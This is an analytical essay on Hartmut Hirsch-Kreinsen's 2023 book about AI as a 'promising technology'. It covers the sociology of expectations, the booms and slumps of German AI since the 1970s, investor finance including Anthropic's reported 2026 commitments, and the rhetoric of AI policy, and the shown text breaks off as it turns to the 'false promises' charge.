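# Hartmut Hirsch-Kreinsen's "Das Versprechen der Künstlichen Intelligenz" (2023): AI as a technology driven by promises

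## What the book asks and what it is based on

*Das Versprechen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* ("The Promise of Artificial Intelligence", 2023), by the German sociologist Hartmut Hirsch-Kreinsen, is a book of just under 300 pages on the uneven history of artificial intelligence (AI). Since the mid-1950s, researchers in this field have tried to build machines for tasks that otherwise take human perception and thought. Several times, governments and companies put a lot of money into AI, lost patience and withdrew, in slumps known as AI winters. Hirsch-Kreinsen asks why interest came back each time, and argues that promises about AI's future are a large part of the reason. These promises attract researchers, firms, ministries and the public before the technology can do what was promised.

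Hirsch-Kreinsen held the chair of economic and industrial sociology at TU Dortmund University from 1997 to 2015. He has spent most of his career studying industrial work, starting with a dissertation on computer systems in machine-tool companies. According to TU Dortmund's *Curriculum Vitae*, he has sat since 2013 on the scientific advisory committee for Industrie 4.0, the German programme for digitally networked manufacturing.

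This account relies on other texts instead of the book itself. The main one is *Das Versprechen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2024), a review by Michael Faust, a sociologist at the Sociological Research Institute in Göttingen. Hirsch-Kreinsen also presented the same research in a working paper, *Soziale Dynamik der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2022), and an English article, *Artificial intelligence* (2023). He and his Dortmund colleague Thorben Krokowski presented it again in *Technologieversprechen Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), which cites specific pages of the book. The last source is a report of a talk Hirsch-Kreinsen gave in 2024.

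### The question

In the usual account of AI's ups and downs, people expected more than the programs of the day could do and were disappointed. Then faster computers, usable neural networks and the mass of data on the internet revived the field. Hirsch-Kreinsen accepts much of this, but he objects that it treats information technology as the main cause and never looks systematically at the social conditions under which people develop, fund and adopt the technology.

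He also asks why scientific and public interest in AI did not end permanently after a slump, which the technical account explains less well. A company that wrote off its investment in one wave of AI has good reason to avoid the next. Better computers may explain why a second attempt could work, but someone still has to persuade the company to try again.

### How a promise moves a technology forward

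The theory comes from Harro van Lente and Arie Rip's 1998 essay "Expectations in Technological Developments". In the subtitle, they call expectations "prospective structures to be filled in by agency". Roughly, people sketch tasks and roles that do not exist yet, and others then act to fill them. Hirsch-Kreinsen also draws on later work in this tradition, above all a 2006 article by Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente on the sociology of expectations in science and technology.

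Hirsch-Kreinsen's argument starts from uncertainty, since nobody who decides to invest in a new technology can know whether it will work, what it will cost or who will buy it. Shared expectations make that uncertainty manageable. In the 2022 working paper, he holds that this applies to small improvements of existing technology as well as to radically new technology. A *technology promise* (Technologieversprechen) is a shared story about what a technology will do, which draws people, money and policy to the technology before it can deliver. A *promising technology* is one whose development is driven by such promises.

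A technological promise usually starts with a few promoters. Faust notes in summarising the book that they tend to believe in the benefits themselves while also pursuing their own interests. Their promise has a wider effect only once many others believe it too. Those others can want quite different things, and in the German case they did not have to agree on what AI was for. A senior ministry official told Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski that politicians saw in AI a "lighthouse" project that would let them present themselves as forward-looking. Companies such as Siemens and Bosch wanted new markets for automation technology. AI researchers were convinced that their discipline had a great future and needed resources to prove it.

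Once they have joined, the promise gives them a common direction, which makes it easier to coordinate their plans and release money for research. The promise then becomes more concrete, the participants draft a research agenda, and development work begins, each strengthening the others. If this goes well, a *sociotechnical field* forms, in which researchers, firms, ministries and regulators orient themselves to one technology and to each other. Such fields vary in stability, and the one that formed around AI in West Germany in the 1980s fell apart within a decade.

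The promise of a technology can change over time. It can also stop convincing people, either because the expectations they once shared are barely met or not met at all, or because harmful consequences come to predominate. Its promoters may then renew it in altered form. Hirsch-Kreinsen argues that this has happened in every phase of AI's development.

A promise must be vague but also close to current research, and these requirements conflict. A precise promise, such as "this program will diagnose faults in this type of pump by 1985", interests only people who use such pumps, and anyone can check in 1985 whether it came true. But if the promise is too far from current research, its audience won't see an unused possibility in it and, Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski write, citing pages 17 and 18 of the book, will dismiss it as the fantasy of a few technology freaks. The book discusses at length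 the rhetoric that AI's promoters use to meet both requirements.

The second demand makes technical progress part of the theory's explanation, so a promise should attract no supporters unless there is some visible advance behind it.

### Necessary, but not sufficient

Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski call the rapid progress of computing and data technology a necessary condition of AI's development, since it removes obstacles, opens new uses and extends the limits of application. But they deny that this progress is enough to explain the course AI has taken, with its booms and slumps, so the book's claim is narrower than "AI is hype".

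The opposing view is *technological determinism*, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to adapt to it. If this were true, Hirsch-Kreinsen writes in the working paper, certain steps in development would be unavoidable, and the technology would move towards one clear end point, such as a particular design of system. Like most sociologists of technology, he rejects this view, arguing that people with interests decide which innovations to pursue and how. In *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence*, Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2024) criticise the related assumption that whatever a digital technology could do will directly become economic and social reality. In their view, many economic, social and political factors intervene.

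This argument is convincing against determinism in that strict form, but it is less clear how well it works against the ordinary technical explanation. Someone can credit faster chips and larger data sets with AI's revival without believing in unavoidable steps or a single end point. They need only hold that big promises follow technical advances after a short delay, and that the advances determine the timing. The history of neural networks (programs loosely modelled on nerve cells) can support either side. They go back to mathematical models of the 1940s and first experiments in the 1950s, and researchers took up some of these ideas again only much later. This gap seems to count against the view that technology unfolds by its own logic, but the slow computers of the period may also explain it.

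Hirsch-Kreinsen also makes a larger claim, that promises have played a major role in starting, shaping and above all sustaining AI's development in all its phases. Showing that technology alone does not explain the booms would not establish this, because other social causes could help explain them, and because by his own account people believe promises only when there is technical progress. If new promises and new methods always appear together, it is hard to tell which of them attracted the funding. It is easier to tell in periods when methods improve and nobody promises much, or when large promises attract funding well before anything useful exists. German AI since the 1970s has possible examples of both.

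### What counts as AI

The book devotes a chapter to why AI has no generally accepted definition, and Faust recommends this chapter to anyone who wants to find their way in current debates. Hirsch-Kreinsen settles on a broad definition, which the companion papers take from a standard German handbook by Günther Görz and colleagues. In this definition, AI is a scientific discipline that aims to "operationalise" human achievements of perception and understanding and to make them available through technical systems. Operationalising them means turning them into procedures that a machine can carry out. The definition does not tie AI to a particular method, and it leaves open how much of human thinking can be operationalised.

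*Weak AI* rests on the assumption that computers can calculate any part of human thought that people can express formally, and it solves only specific problems. *Strong AI* aims at a general intelligence that would equal or surpass human abilities in all fields. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not fit neatly into either category, because they handle many kinds of task without obviously being general in the strong sense.

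The other distinction is about method. *Symbolic AI* works with explicit rules. Its best-known products are expert systems, which apply hand-written rules taken from specialists. *Neural* or *connectionist* AI recognises patterns without such rules, for example faces in a photograph or objects in front of a self-driving car. Most of today's machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data, builds on neural networks. Hirsch-Kreinsen uses this distinction to separate the phases of AI's history, but he thinks the approaches continue side by side because no single one reproduces or explains every aspect of intelligent behaviour.

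The broad definition is convenient for a sociologist because the promise of AI has persisted through several complete changes of method. But using the same word for different technologies can make them look more alike than they are. An expert system from 1985 and a language model from 2023 both count as AI, yet the failure of the first is weak evidence about the prospects of the second.

### Documents, earlier studies and 16 interviews

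The research for the book began as an expert study that Hirsch-Kreinsen carried out in 2021 and 2022 for a project at the Institute for Social Science Research in Munich. The Federal Ministry of Education and Research, which the book describes as one of the main supporters of AI, provided the funding.

The largest part of Hirsch-Kreinsen's material consists of documents from Germany and abroad: policy statements, position papers, preprints, websites and specialist publications. He also reread his own earlier research on digitalisation. He had already applied the concept of promising technology to Industrie 4.0 in 2016, so he had the theory before he turned to AI.

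The third source is a set of interviews with AI experts, held online between October 2021 and February 2022. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski count 16 interviews. Ten of the interviewees were scientists in basic or applied research, and six were experts from neighbouring disciplines and fields of application. Three of the 16 were retired professors from the first generation of German AI researchers. Each interview lasted at least an hour. Some involved several rounds of feedback in which the experts could discuss first hypotheses, and three experts gave a second long interview. The count is 15 in the 2022 working paper and 19 in the English article. Hirsch-Kreinsen does not explain the difference, though counting the three second interviews separately would raise 16 to 19.

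This material suits some of the book's aims. Documents record what people promised at the time, in their own words, and comparing them with later funding decisions can show whether the wording of a promise reappears in a government programme. Interviews with pioneers can recover what the documents leave out, such as who knew whom and how the field kept going when money was short.

The book's evidence is not well suited to measuring causes. It cannot show how much money would have gone into AI without the promises, and the study of a single country offers no comparison case. The interviewees are mostly insiders. When Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski report that AI researchers pursued their goals with unusual persistence because they shared a conviction that the field had a great future, they rely on the opinion of AI experts. People who stayed in a field that eventually succeeded are likely to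 remember it that way, while those who gave up in the 1990s might remember it differently. Neither employees who work with AI systems nor investors appear as a group in the sample. Still, the insiders were not uncritical, and the documents provide some check on their memories.

The last interview took place about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At the time, the experts thought people had been wrong to equate AI with machine learning, because huge amounts of data and computing power had often failed to yield robust and explainable solutions. The book came out in 2023 and the later papers mention ChatGPT, but we cannot tell from the interviews how the same people would have judged the technology a year later. This affects the book's forecasts far more than its history.

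### How the book is put together

Chapter 1 sketches the theory. A chapter on definitions follows, and then the main part, a history of AI in Germany divided into phases. Chapter 10 covers the limits of AI and the problems of applying it. Around this point, Hirsch-Kreinsen also considers what comes next, and he thinks useful, unspectacular applications will probably spread gradually. The next chapters cover how German and European AI differs, or should differ, from American AI. He argues that it should have more technological independence, closer attention to the needs of industry, and its own ethical standards. Chapters 14 to 16 return to the theory in more detail.

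Faust finds this arrangement unfortunate. The book combines parts that Hirsch-Kreinsen wrote in different contexts, so it is repetitive and in a few places contradictory. The split in the theory bothers Faust most, because readers have to work out for themselves that the last chapters extend the first. He would have preferred a single integrated text. He considers these faults minor compared with what the book offers and ends by urging people to read it. The split still makes the argument harder to test, because readers go through the whole history with only the short version of the theory.

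## The historical evidence: AI in Germany since the 1970s

German AI began in the 1970s, about twenty years after American AI. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski divide its history up to about 2010 into four phases: a scientific niche in the 1970s, a commercial boom in the 1980s, a slump around 1990 and a long consolidation. Another boom has followed since the 2010s. In the book, as Faust (2024) summarises it, the slump is not a separate phase but the end of the commercial one. This suits the theory better, because promises are supposed to drive AI in every phase, and during the slump companies and ministries stopped believing them.

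Much of the detail on the early decades comes from a 1995 study by the sociologist Petra Ahrweiler and from the recollections of computer scientists who took part.

### The 1970s: a scientific niche

In February 1975, about 30 researchers met at the University of Bonn for the first organised German meeting on AI. They gave talks on the field's aims and agreed to circulate a newsletter. Its first issue, from May 1975, is the earliest document of German AI research, and Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski read it as the field's first written promise. It was a promise about science, based on visions from the United States and Britain. The group worked on automated theorem proving, language processing and image recognition, and cared little about applications.

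Hirsch-Kreinsen writes in the English article that established computer scientists partly resisted the AI researchers, who were newcomers. But the AI researchers also depended on them for money, because the federal data-processing programmes funded computer science in general and had no budget for AI.

These were bad years for AI in other countries. In Britain, the Lighthill report of the early 1970s condemned AI's goals as exaggerated, and the government largely stopped funding the field. British researchers lost their undisputed lead in Europe. Critics such as Hubert Dreyfus and Joseph Weizenbaum attacked AI as "alchemy" and misguided technocratic thinking. The scientists Hirsch-Kreinsen consulted for the 2022 working paper said that hardly any of this affected Germany. By the end of the decade, a chess program had brought German AI some press coverage, and the research minister, Hans Matthöfer,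 was calling the new information technologies "modern key technologies".

### The 1980s: how a promise rose and failed

In autumn 1980 the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, often called the father of expert systems, told the annual conference of the German Informatics Society that "knowledge-based" programs would be hugely important for the economy. He said they would configure technical equipment and find faults in it, and he also saw great potential in medical diagnosis, chemical analysis and mineral prospecting. This was the first commercial promise that German AI researchers had heard. It was broad enough to interest many industries, and researchers were already working on this type of program.

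Another reason governments became interested was Japan's Fifth Generation programme, which began in 1982 and aimed to build, within ten years, computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. The West German government responded with a funding programme for information technology that concentrated on AI and related subjects. In 1984 the European Commission and large electronics companies launched ESPRIT, a five-year research programme with 750 million ECU (the European unit of account before the euro). ESPRIT covered information technology as a whole, and Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski don't say how much of the money went to AI. They do report that the programme is still seen as a central influence on the field.

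Companies such as IBM, AEG and Hewlett Packard began to look at expert systems, and IBM opened an institute for them in 1985. Publicly funded joint projects brought companies and universities together. The University of Kaiserslautern created the first German chair in AI in 1983 and gave it to Jörg Siekmann. The research ministry prompted the founding of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), which opened in Saarbrücken and Kaiserslautern in 1988. It was a public-private partnership, and its shareholders included large international companies.

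So far the decade fits the theory closely. A few promoters made a promise, others joined for their own reasons, and funding followed before anyone had shown that expert systems were worth buying. Scientists, research officials and the companies that developed the systems had formed a loose alliance.

Expert systems spread very slowly during the 1980s. According to people involved at the time, manufacturers and scientists were euphoric, while potential users were interested but preferred to wait. The systems were complicated and took a lot of work to introduce, and it was unclear whether the benefits would cover the costs. By the end of the decade, the gap between what had been promised and what was in use was obvious.

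Companies then sharply reduced their own AI research and cut their contributions to the AI institutes, which put some of the institutes at risk. The job market for computer scientists collapsed for a time in the early 1990s. Officials at the research ministry, who had wanted commercial success from the start, became sceptical too. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA moved its money to projects that looked more promising.

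Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski compare this to the "hype cycle" of the consultancy Gartner, a curve in which expectations for a technology rise sharply, crash and then settle at a modest level. The curve describes what happened but doesn't explain it. The promise of expert systems explains the rise fairly well, because scientists, ministries and manufacturers all stood to gain from developing them and could act on a forecast. The fall had more to do with the systems themselves, which users had to pay for and which often did too little for them. Further promises would hardly have changed that.

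### Quiet years

Between the early 1990s and the late 2000s, AI work in Germany took place mostly in universities and research institutes. One computer scientist titled a 1993 article "AI on the path to normality". Another told Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski that until the turn of the millennium the field had only modest successes, which people often ridiculed. The government funded AI selectively, and the number of companies holding shares in the DFKI fell markedly. Many companies had also lost money on computer-integrated manufacturing, an earlier attempt to network and automate whole factories, and managers in the 1990s were more interested in reorganising their firms than in buying technology.

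Research continued nevertheless. Scientists returned to neural networks, which American researchers had put aside in the 1960s, and worked on speech, images and the first autonomous robots. Siekmann wrote in 1994 that the boom had left Germany with a research structure unmatched elsewhere in Europe.

This period fits poorly with the claim that promises sustained AI in all its phases. Faust reports that promises hardly mattered in these years. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski agree that there were no far-reaching promises, but they treat a 1991 position paper by the German AI institutes as a renewed promise with subdued prospects. That position paper names fundamental questions about intelligence and lists practical research areas. If that counts as a technology promise, almost any funded discipline has one, and the claim is true by definition. It seems more likely that professorships and institutes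 kept the field alive. Many of these dated from the 1980s, so the old promise may have had its most lasting effect through them, after people had stopped believing in it.

### The boom since the 2010s

Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski attribute the next boom to the general spread of digital systems as well as the usual technical reasons. This time the promise developed in discussions that followed the launch of Industrie 4.0 in 2011, rather than from a single lecture or document. Wolfgang Wahlster, the founding scientific director of the DFKI, argued that AI should extend that programme into a "second wave of digitalisation".

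The economic forecasts were large and increased over time. A 2018 forecast, which Hirsch-Kreinsen cites in the working paper, was that AI would add about €31.8 billion to German manufacturing output within five years. By 2023 the director of the German Economic Institute spoke of about €330 billion, mainly in manufacturing, though the two forecasts don't measure quite the same thing. Beyond industry, supporters expected AI to improve transport, medical diagnosis and care for the elderly, to save energy, and to help disabled people take part in working life.

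Hirsch-Kreinsen calls the people who formulated this promise the AI community. Academic AI researchers formed its core. It also included business associations, officials from several ministries, and software and electrical companies, some of which had lost interest after the 1980s. Acatech, the German academy of engineering sciences, gave these groups a place to reconcile their interests.

Their influence is easiest to follow in the expert forum on autonomous systems. More than 60 people from research, industry, consultancies and ministries worked on its recommendations, which acatech's president and others handed to the chancellor at the CeBIT trade fair in 2017. The new government included them in its coalition agreement early in 2018 and developed them in its High-Tech Strategy that autumn. A separate federal AI strategy followed in November. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's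 *The Role of Trust in the German AI Strategy*, the strategy's aims included defending Germany's position in research, making its industry more competitive and establishing "AI made in Germany" as a global brand.

This is good evidence that the AI community shaped policy, but weaker evidence that outsiders persuaded the government, because ministry officials had sat on the forum themselves. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski give no total for the public money that followed. The experts they interviewed thought it had also drawn in private investment.

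### Why the alliance held this time

The new alliance again brought together science, research policy and business, as in the 1980s. One difference was that it promised a broader range of applications. The promise of the 1980s had depended heavily on expert systems, and little was left of it when they disappointed. From the 2010s on, a failure in self-driving cars, for example, did not discredit AI in medicine or machine maintenance.

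The partners also interacted more. In the English article, Hirsch-Kreinsen points to permanent advisory bodies, publicly funded development projects, state-backed centres for passing research on to companies, and institutes that companies helped to fund. The partners' interests differed but were compatible. Many specialised start-ups had joined the established companies as partners, and by 2020 the German AI Association had more than 250 members.

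Critics, meanwhile, gained a role in official bodies and funded research. The Bundestag set up a commission of inquiry on AI that sat from 2018 to 2020, the government appointed a data ethics commission, and questions such as how to make AI decisions understandable became research topics with their own funding. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski think this defused much of the criticism and probably made the public more willing to accept AI.

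All of this is plausible, but some of it may be a result of AI's success rather than a cause, since companies join committees and found start-ups when a technology looks profitable. The simpler reason most of the interviewed experts gave for expecting the boom to last was that people already used AI in everyday life. That wasn't true in the 1980s, so we can't tell from the collapse of that decade's alliance whether better committees would have saved it.

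### Does the history show that society shaped AI?

The best evidence for social shaping comes from the 1970s, when the field shrank in Britain and grew in Germany, although researchers in both countries had access to much the same ideas. Funding decisions can explain this difference much better than the state of the technology. A damning report led the British government to withdraw its support, while German researchers were protected within computer science. The German researchers had also promised the public very little, so people had less reason to be disappointed.

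Still, the German field was tiny. A group of thirty people with a newsletter can grow during almost any international slump, and a government saves little by cutting its funding. The comparison shows that institutions matter, but it is weaker evidence about the role of promises.

The industrial focus of German AI is another argument for social shaping, and I find it more convincing than the growth of the 1970s.

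German policymakers hoped to strengthen manufacturing with AI in the 1980s, when it meant hand-written rules, and again in the 2010s, when it meant neural networks. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski attribute this continued focus to manufacturing's weight in the German economy, its close ties with research and its well-trained engineers and technicians. The focus was also partly strategic. Acatech conceded in 2020 that the United States and China were far ahead in basic AI tools, but saw German advantages in industrial applications. One interviewed scientist called these applications niches, too small for the global digital companies but large enough to be worthwhile for German developers.

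The timing of the latest boom counts against the theory. The boom coincided with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and the German forum and strategy came several years after it began. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski accept technical progress as a necessary condition and write that the advances of these years made it possible to reformulate the promise. One would expect the same under the ordinary technical explanation.

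A purely technical explanation also fits the quiet years, when methods improved but not yet enough to produce much that companies could sell. It fits the funding of the 1980s less well, because that money arrived before useful products did. Even then, promises were only part of the cause. In both German booms, governments also acted because they feared falling behind other countries, first Japan and later the United States and China.

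More generally, no course of events could contradict the theory if a boom shows that people believed a promise, a slump that they stopped believing it, and a revival that someone renewed it. The theory does require a promise to connect with current research, but the promise of expert systems seemed to do so and failed anyway. To predict anything, the theory would need a rule for identifying in advance which promises will last. The German history suggests that a promise tied to a single product fails with that product, while a broad one survives individual failures. But one boom that collapsed and one that has lasted are too few cases to test this rule.

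### Investors and technology companies

Faust praises the book for showing how important scientists were, where other accounts look only at technology companies. His main objection to its analysis is that it neglects investors, lenders and analysts. He points out that public funding is not the main source of money for developing and applying new technology, and that huge sums come from financing rounds before a company goes public, stock market flotations and share valuations.

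This omission does little harm for the 1970s, because the state paid for most of what happened then, but it is serious for the present boom. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported purchase and lease commitments of $895.4 billion when it amended its stock market filing in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) reports. Anthropic will therefore pay out the equivalent of ESPRIT's entire five-year budget every couple of weeks, even with a generous allowance for inflation.

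The total calls for some caution because the payments stretch to 2045 and $213.8 billion of them depend on contractual conditions or can be cancelled, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The figure also concerns an American company, while the book is about Germany. But German AI has always been closely tied to American AI, and a history of the current boom that concentrates on ministries and research institutes leaves out most of the money.

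Faust's objection doesn't refute the theory of promises, since he says himself that investors, too, rely on promises that many people believe. Anthropic's figures illustrate this. The payments due in those twelve months are slightly higher than a full year's revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, so the plan makes sense only if sales keep growing or investors keep paying. But $16.96 billion in revenue in three months means that customers are buying the product now, whereas in the 1980s they mostly waited.

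In *Mythos der Maschine?* (2024), the German social scientists Heiland, Schütt and two colleagues argue that power is shifting to the large technology companies, and that the boom in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) is not mainly the work of venture capitalists. They attribute this shift to competition that now depends above all on computing capacity and data centres. The American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 32, 22 and 11 per cent of the cloud market, and almost anyone who wants to develop a large general model has to rent from a cloud provider or work with a technology company. The researchers call their assessment debatable, but Anthropic's enormous infrastructure commitments fit it well.

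On this reading, a promise matters less than who owns the machines needed to fulfil it. Heiland and colleagues do not dismiss promises, and they note that industry mostly sets the agenda in media coverage of AI. Hirsch-Kreinsen instead places academics at the centre of the AI community. Both accounts may be right, since he describes how German policy came about and they describe an international market.

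Their argument also bears on the technological independence, or *technological sovereignty*, that Hirsch-Kreinsen wants for Europe. The separate ethical standards he recommends are partly a sales argument. The Sozialforschungsstelle Dortmund's *Trustworthy AI Made in Germany and Europe* announces a paper in which he and Krokowski discuss the official hope that "trustworthy AI" will give Europe a decisive advantage over American and Chinese rivals. In the paper's subtitle, they ask whether it is a "sales gimmick". Industrial niches may well give German companies a market of their own, but not data centres, and a company that adapts a large American model for its factories still depends on the model's supplier.

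## The analysis of language: why the promise of AI persuades

German companies and ministries twice put money into AI before they could know what they would get for it. Hirsch-Kreinsen thinks the wording of the promise helped persuade them. *„False Promises“ der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, a working paper by Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2023), cites the book (p. 243 ff.) for this analysis and adds the harsher charge that the promises of AI are false.

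### Reading AI policy as a management fashion

Hirsch-Kreinsen borrows his approach from research on business advice. In *Rhetoric and Myth in Management Fashion* (1997), Alfred Kieser used a count of publications to show that management concepts come and go like fashions. He argued that these fashions consist mainly of rhetoric, and that management book authors, publishers and seminar organisers are among those who most influence their rise and fall.

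Successful management concepts simplify, take arguments out of context, seem urgent, come with numbers, and connect with everyday life. Hirsch-Kreinsen looks for these features in policy papers, association statements and media reports about AI.

Analysing the language of a claim can show how it attracts support, for example by giving a hospital and a car maker each a reason to back the same programme. It can't show whether the claim is true, because a correct forecast may also be simple, urgent and full of numbers. It also can't prove that anyone was persuaded. That requires tracing the wording to a decision, as with the expert forum whose recommendations ended up in the 2018 coalition agreement.

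Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski may also have found what they expected, since the list of features came from Hirsch-Kreinsen's earlier work on Industrie 4.0. They don't report how often each feature occurs or compare the AI documents with those of a technology that failed to attract support. If those documents used the same language, the language would explain much less of the support for AI.

### The devices in the German documents

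The most important device is the term "artificial intelligence" itself. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski call it a "very loose umbrella term", a phrase they borrow from the technology critic Frederike Kaltheuner. The expert forum's 2017 report covered fields as different as rail traffic and medical diagnosis, so a railway company and a hospital could both see it as relevant to them, although they would need quite different systems. In the working paper, they compare the promise to a "boundary object", a term from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer for something that groups with different aims can all use without agreeing on what it is.

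Promoters also describe machines in words normally used for people, such as "intelligent", "learning" and "autonomous". Two of the bodies that shaped German AI policy have such words in their names: the forum on autonomous systems and the Plattform Lernende Systeme (Learning Systems Platform), an expert network that the research ministry set up. Peter Brödner, a long-standing German critic of AI, complains that this language turns calculation procedures into "learning machines". One interviewee called the whole vocabulary an "erroneous ontology", meaning a mistaken idea of what humans and machines are. That seems too harsh for the technical literature, where "learning" has a fairly precise meaning, though readers of a ministry brochure are unlikely to know that meaning.

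Another rhetorical device is to present AI as inevitable. The federal government's 2018 strategy stated that AI had reached a new phase of maturity and was becoming a driver of digitalisation "in all areas of life", and ranked it with the steam engine and electricity. In the same year, the government's Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation saw a "great need for action" if Germany was to hold a good position in international competition. If AI is coming anyway, a country can only choose whether to adopt it early or late, and nobody has to argue about whether the country wants it.

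Growth forecasts suggest how much it could cost to adopt AI late. The German Economic Institute, for example, estimates that companies could generate about €330 billion in additional gross value added by using AI for automation. Such figures look like measurements, but in *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence*, Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski object that they rest mainly on the assessments of scientific and technical experts. These experts often belong to the AI community that makes the promise, so the forecasts may add less independent support than they seem to.

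Companies that still hesitate to adopt AI hear about others that have succeeded with it. The Plattform Lernende Systeme publishes a map of AI applications in Germany, which Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski cite as an example of generalising from single cases. A manager can learn from a collection of successes that AI can work in some companies, but would also need to know about failed projects to estimate the odds for another company.

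The promise appeals to people with no interest in factories by offering desirable social change. In a 2017 position paper, the digital industry association Bitkom and the DFKI predicted that AI would revolutionise how people work, learn, communicate, consume and live. They added that it could help people with disabilities, poor language skills or limited mobility take part in society more equally, a goal few politicians would want to oppose.

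Finally, a promise needs good timing and has to hit what Kieser calls the "nerve of the time". Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski think AI did so in the 2010s because many people already believed that Germany had to modernise through digital technology. They add that the Covid-19 pandemic gave this idea another push. Timing is the least useful item on the list, because people usually recognise good timing by the success that follows. Feigenbaum's 1980 lecture on expert systems also seemed well timed, since Japan's programme followed only two years later.

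### The intelligent machine and the hope of avoiding politics

Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski don't think these devices are enough to explain why the promise has lasted so long. They trace its appeal to a much older story, the *myth of the intelligent machine*, in which people build a machine that equals or surpasses human intelligence. Their examples run from Talos, the bronze giant who guarded Crete in Greek mythology, through Wolfgang von Kempelen's chess-playing "Turk" to the computer HAL in Stanley Kubrick's *2001*. They suggest that the myth attracts people partly because such a machine would make up for human weaknesses.

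In the working paper, they write that the myth of AI is neither right nor wrong, only more or less alive, and that people have to keep renewing it. Public spectacles help renew it, such as the victories of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and of DeepMind's AlphaGo over a leading Go player in 2016, and the German government's yearly digital summits.

The name of the field draws on the same story. John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" for the Dartmouth conference of 1956, and one of the interviewed experts called this a "genialer PR-Coup", a brilliant publicity coup. The name connected a small research field with the growing enthusiasm for computers, and it still leads people to imagine far more than a particular program can do. But the name can't have been decisive, because the field had the same one when the British government and DARPA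 cut its funding.

Another part of the appeal is political. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the internet industry, uses the word *solutionism* for the habit of treating complex social situations as well-defined problems that the right algorithm can solve. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski see this habit in the hope that AI will help with the climate crisis. Climate policy involves disputes over who pays, who loses their job and which research to trust, and a "smart" solution seems to make these disputes unnecessary. They see this hope as part of a technocratic dream of steering society rationally, without conflicts of interest or slow democratic procedures.

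They are probably right that some people find AI attractive for this reason, but there is little evidence that this dream guided German policy. The working paper's most explicit example comes from the American computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who imagined a "global algorithm" that would bring peace and harmony if people carried it out methodically. The German government, by contrast, made the ethical, legal and institutional embedding of AI one of the three goals of its strategy, so it at least acknowledged that there is something to argue about. A ministry can also fund AI for more efficient power grids without believing that this will settle climate policy.

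A larger difficulty is that the myth and most of the devices hardly change. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski write that this rhetoric has shaped AI from its beginnings, and the myth goes back to antiquity. Something present throughout can't explain why interest was high in 1985, low in 1995 and high again in 2015, or why some waves of hype are larger than others. In *The mechanisms of AI hype and its planetary and social costs*, Markelius, Wright and colleagues (2024) compared the current wave with earlier ones and concluded that its magnitude has no historical precedent. If the story is much the same each time, the difference must come from something else, most likely what the systems can do and how much money is available.

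The myth is more useful for answering the book's other question, why interest in AI came back after each slump. A company that has lost money on expert systems has no reason to want another one, but it may still be curious about an intelligent machine, and researchers can present a new method as the next attempt to build one.

### Does criticism feed the boom?

Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski argue that criticism has hardly slowed the AI boom and has even become part of it. In their account, this happens mainly because official bodies such as the parliamentary inquiry and the data ethics commission take up the critics' concerns, which then become further tasks for the field. In March 2023 the German Ethics Council, an independent advisory body, followed with a long opinion on humans and machines.

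In their working paper, Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski cite historical research to claim that confrontation with critics strengthens technological myths. They see the 2023 calls for a moratorium on AI development as an example. Anyone who wants to pause a technology because it is so powerful has accepted the promoters' view of its power. Faust likewise begins his review by observing that those who hope AI will bring salvation and those who feel threatened by it agree that it is extremely powerful and will prevail. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski also suspect that the developers who issued warnings wanted to forestall stricter rules and protect their investments. Some may have, but their motives are hard to establish from the text of a warning.

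The institutional argument also has a weakness, because any outcome seems to support it. If a commission changes nothing, one could say that it has absorbed the criticism, and if it leads to stricter rules, that it has made AI more acceptable. The two authors admit that it is hard to know what practical effects the guidelines and debates will have. But others can at least check whether the public has become more willing to accept AI, as the two authors expected.

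By late 2026 there is little sign of this in the United States, where surveys regularly find more adults concerned than excited about AI. But the United States is an imperfect test of an argument about German institutions. International surveys tend to find people in Europe and North America more nervous about AI than people in Asia. Europe has put a lot of effort into ethics councils and "trustworthy AI", so its nervousness counts somewhat against the idea that such bodies calm the public, though Europeans might be even more nervous without them.

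The polls are easier to reconcile with Faust's observation, because people who worry about what AI will do usually believe it can do a lot. Potential customers in the 1980s mostly doubted that expert systems were worth the trouble, whereas many people now believe AI is powerful and dislike where it is going. The promise can therefore remain convincing while becoming unwelcome. The theory allows for this, since a promise can also lose its legitimacy when harmful consequences predominate, but Hirsch-Kreinsen's German history contains no example of a promise losing legitimacy this way.

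Companies have kept investing in AI despite this unease, so the modest claim that criticism has hardly slowed the boom still holds. But the claim that criticism feeds the boom looks doubtful, because taking up the criticism doesn't seem to have reassured the public.

### Are the promises false?

The phrase "false promises" comes from *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a March 2023 *New York Times* essay by the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski extend the essay's charge against ChatGPT and similar programs to AI in general.

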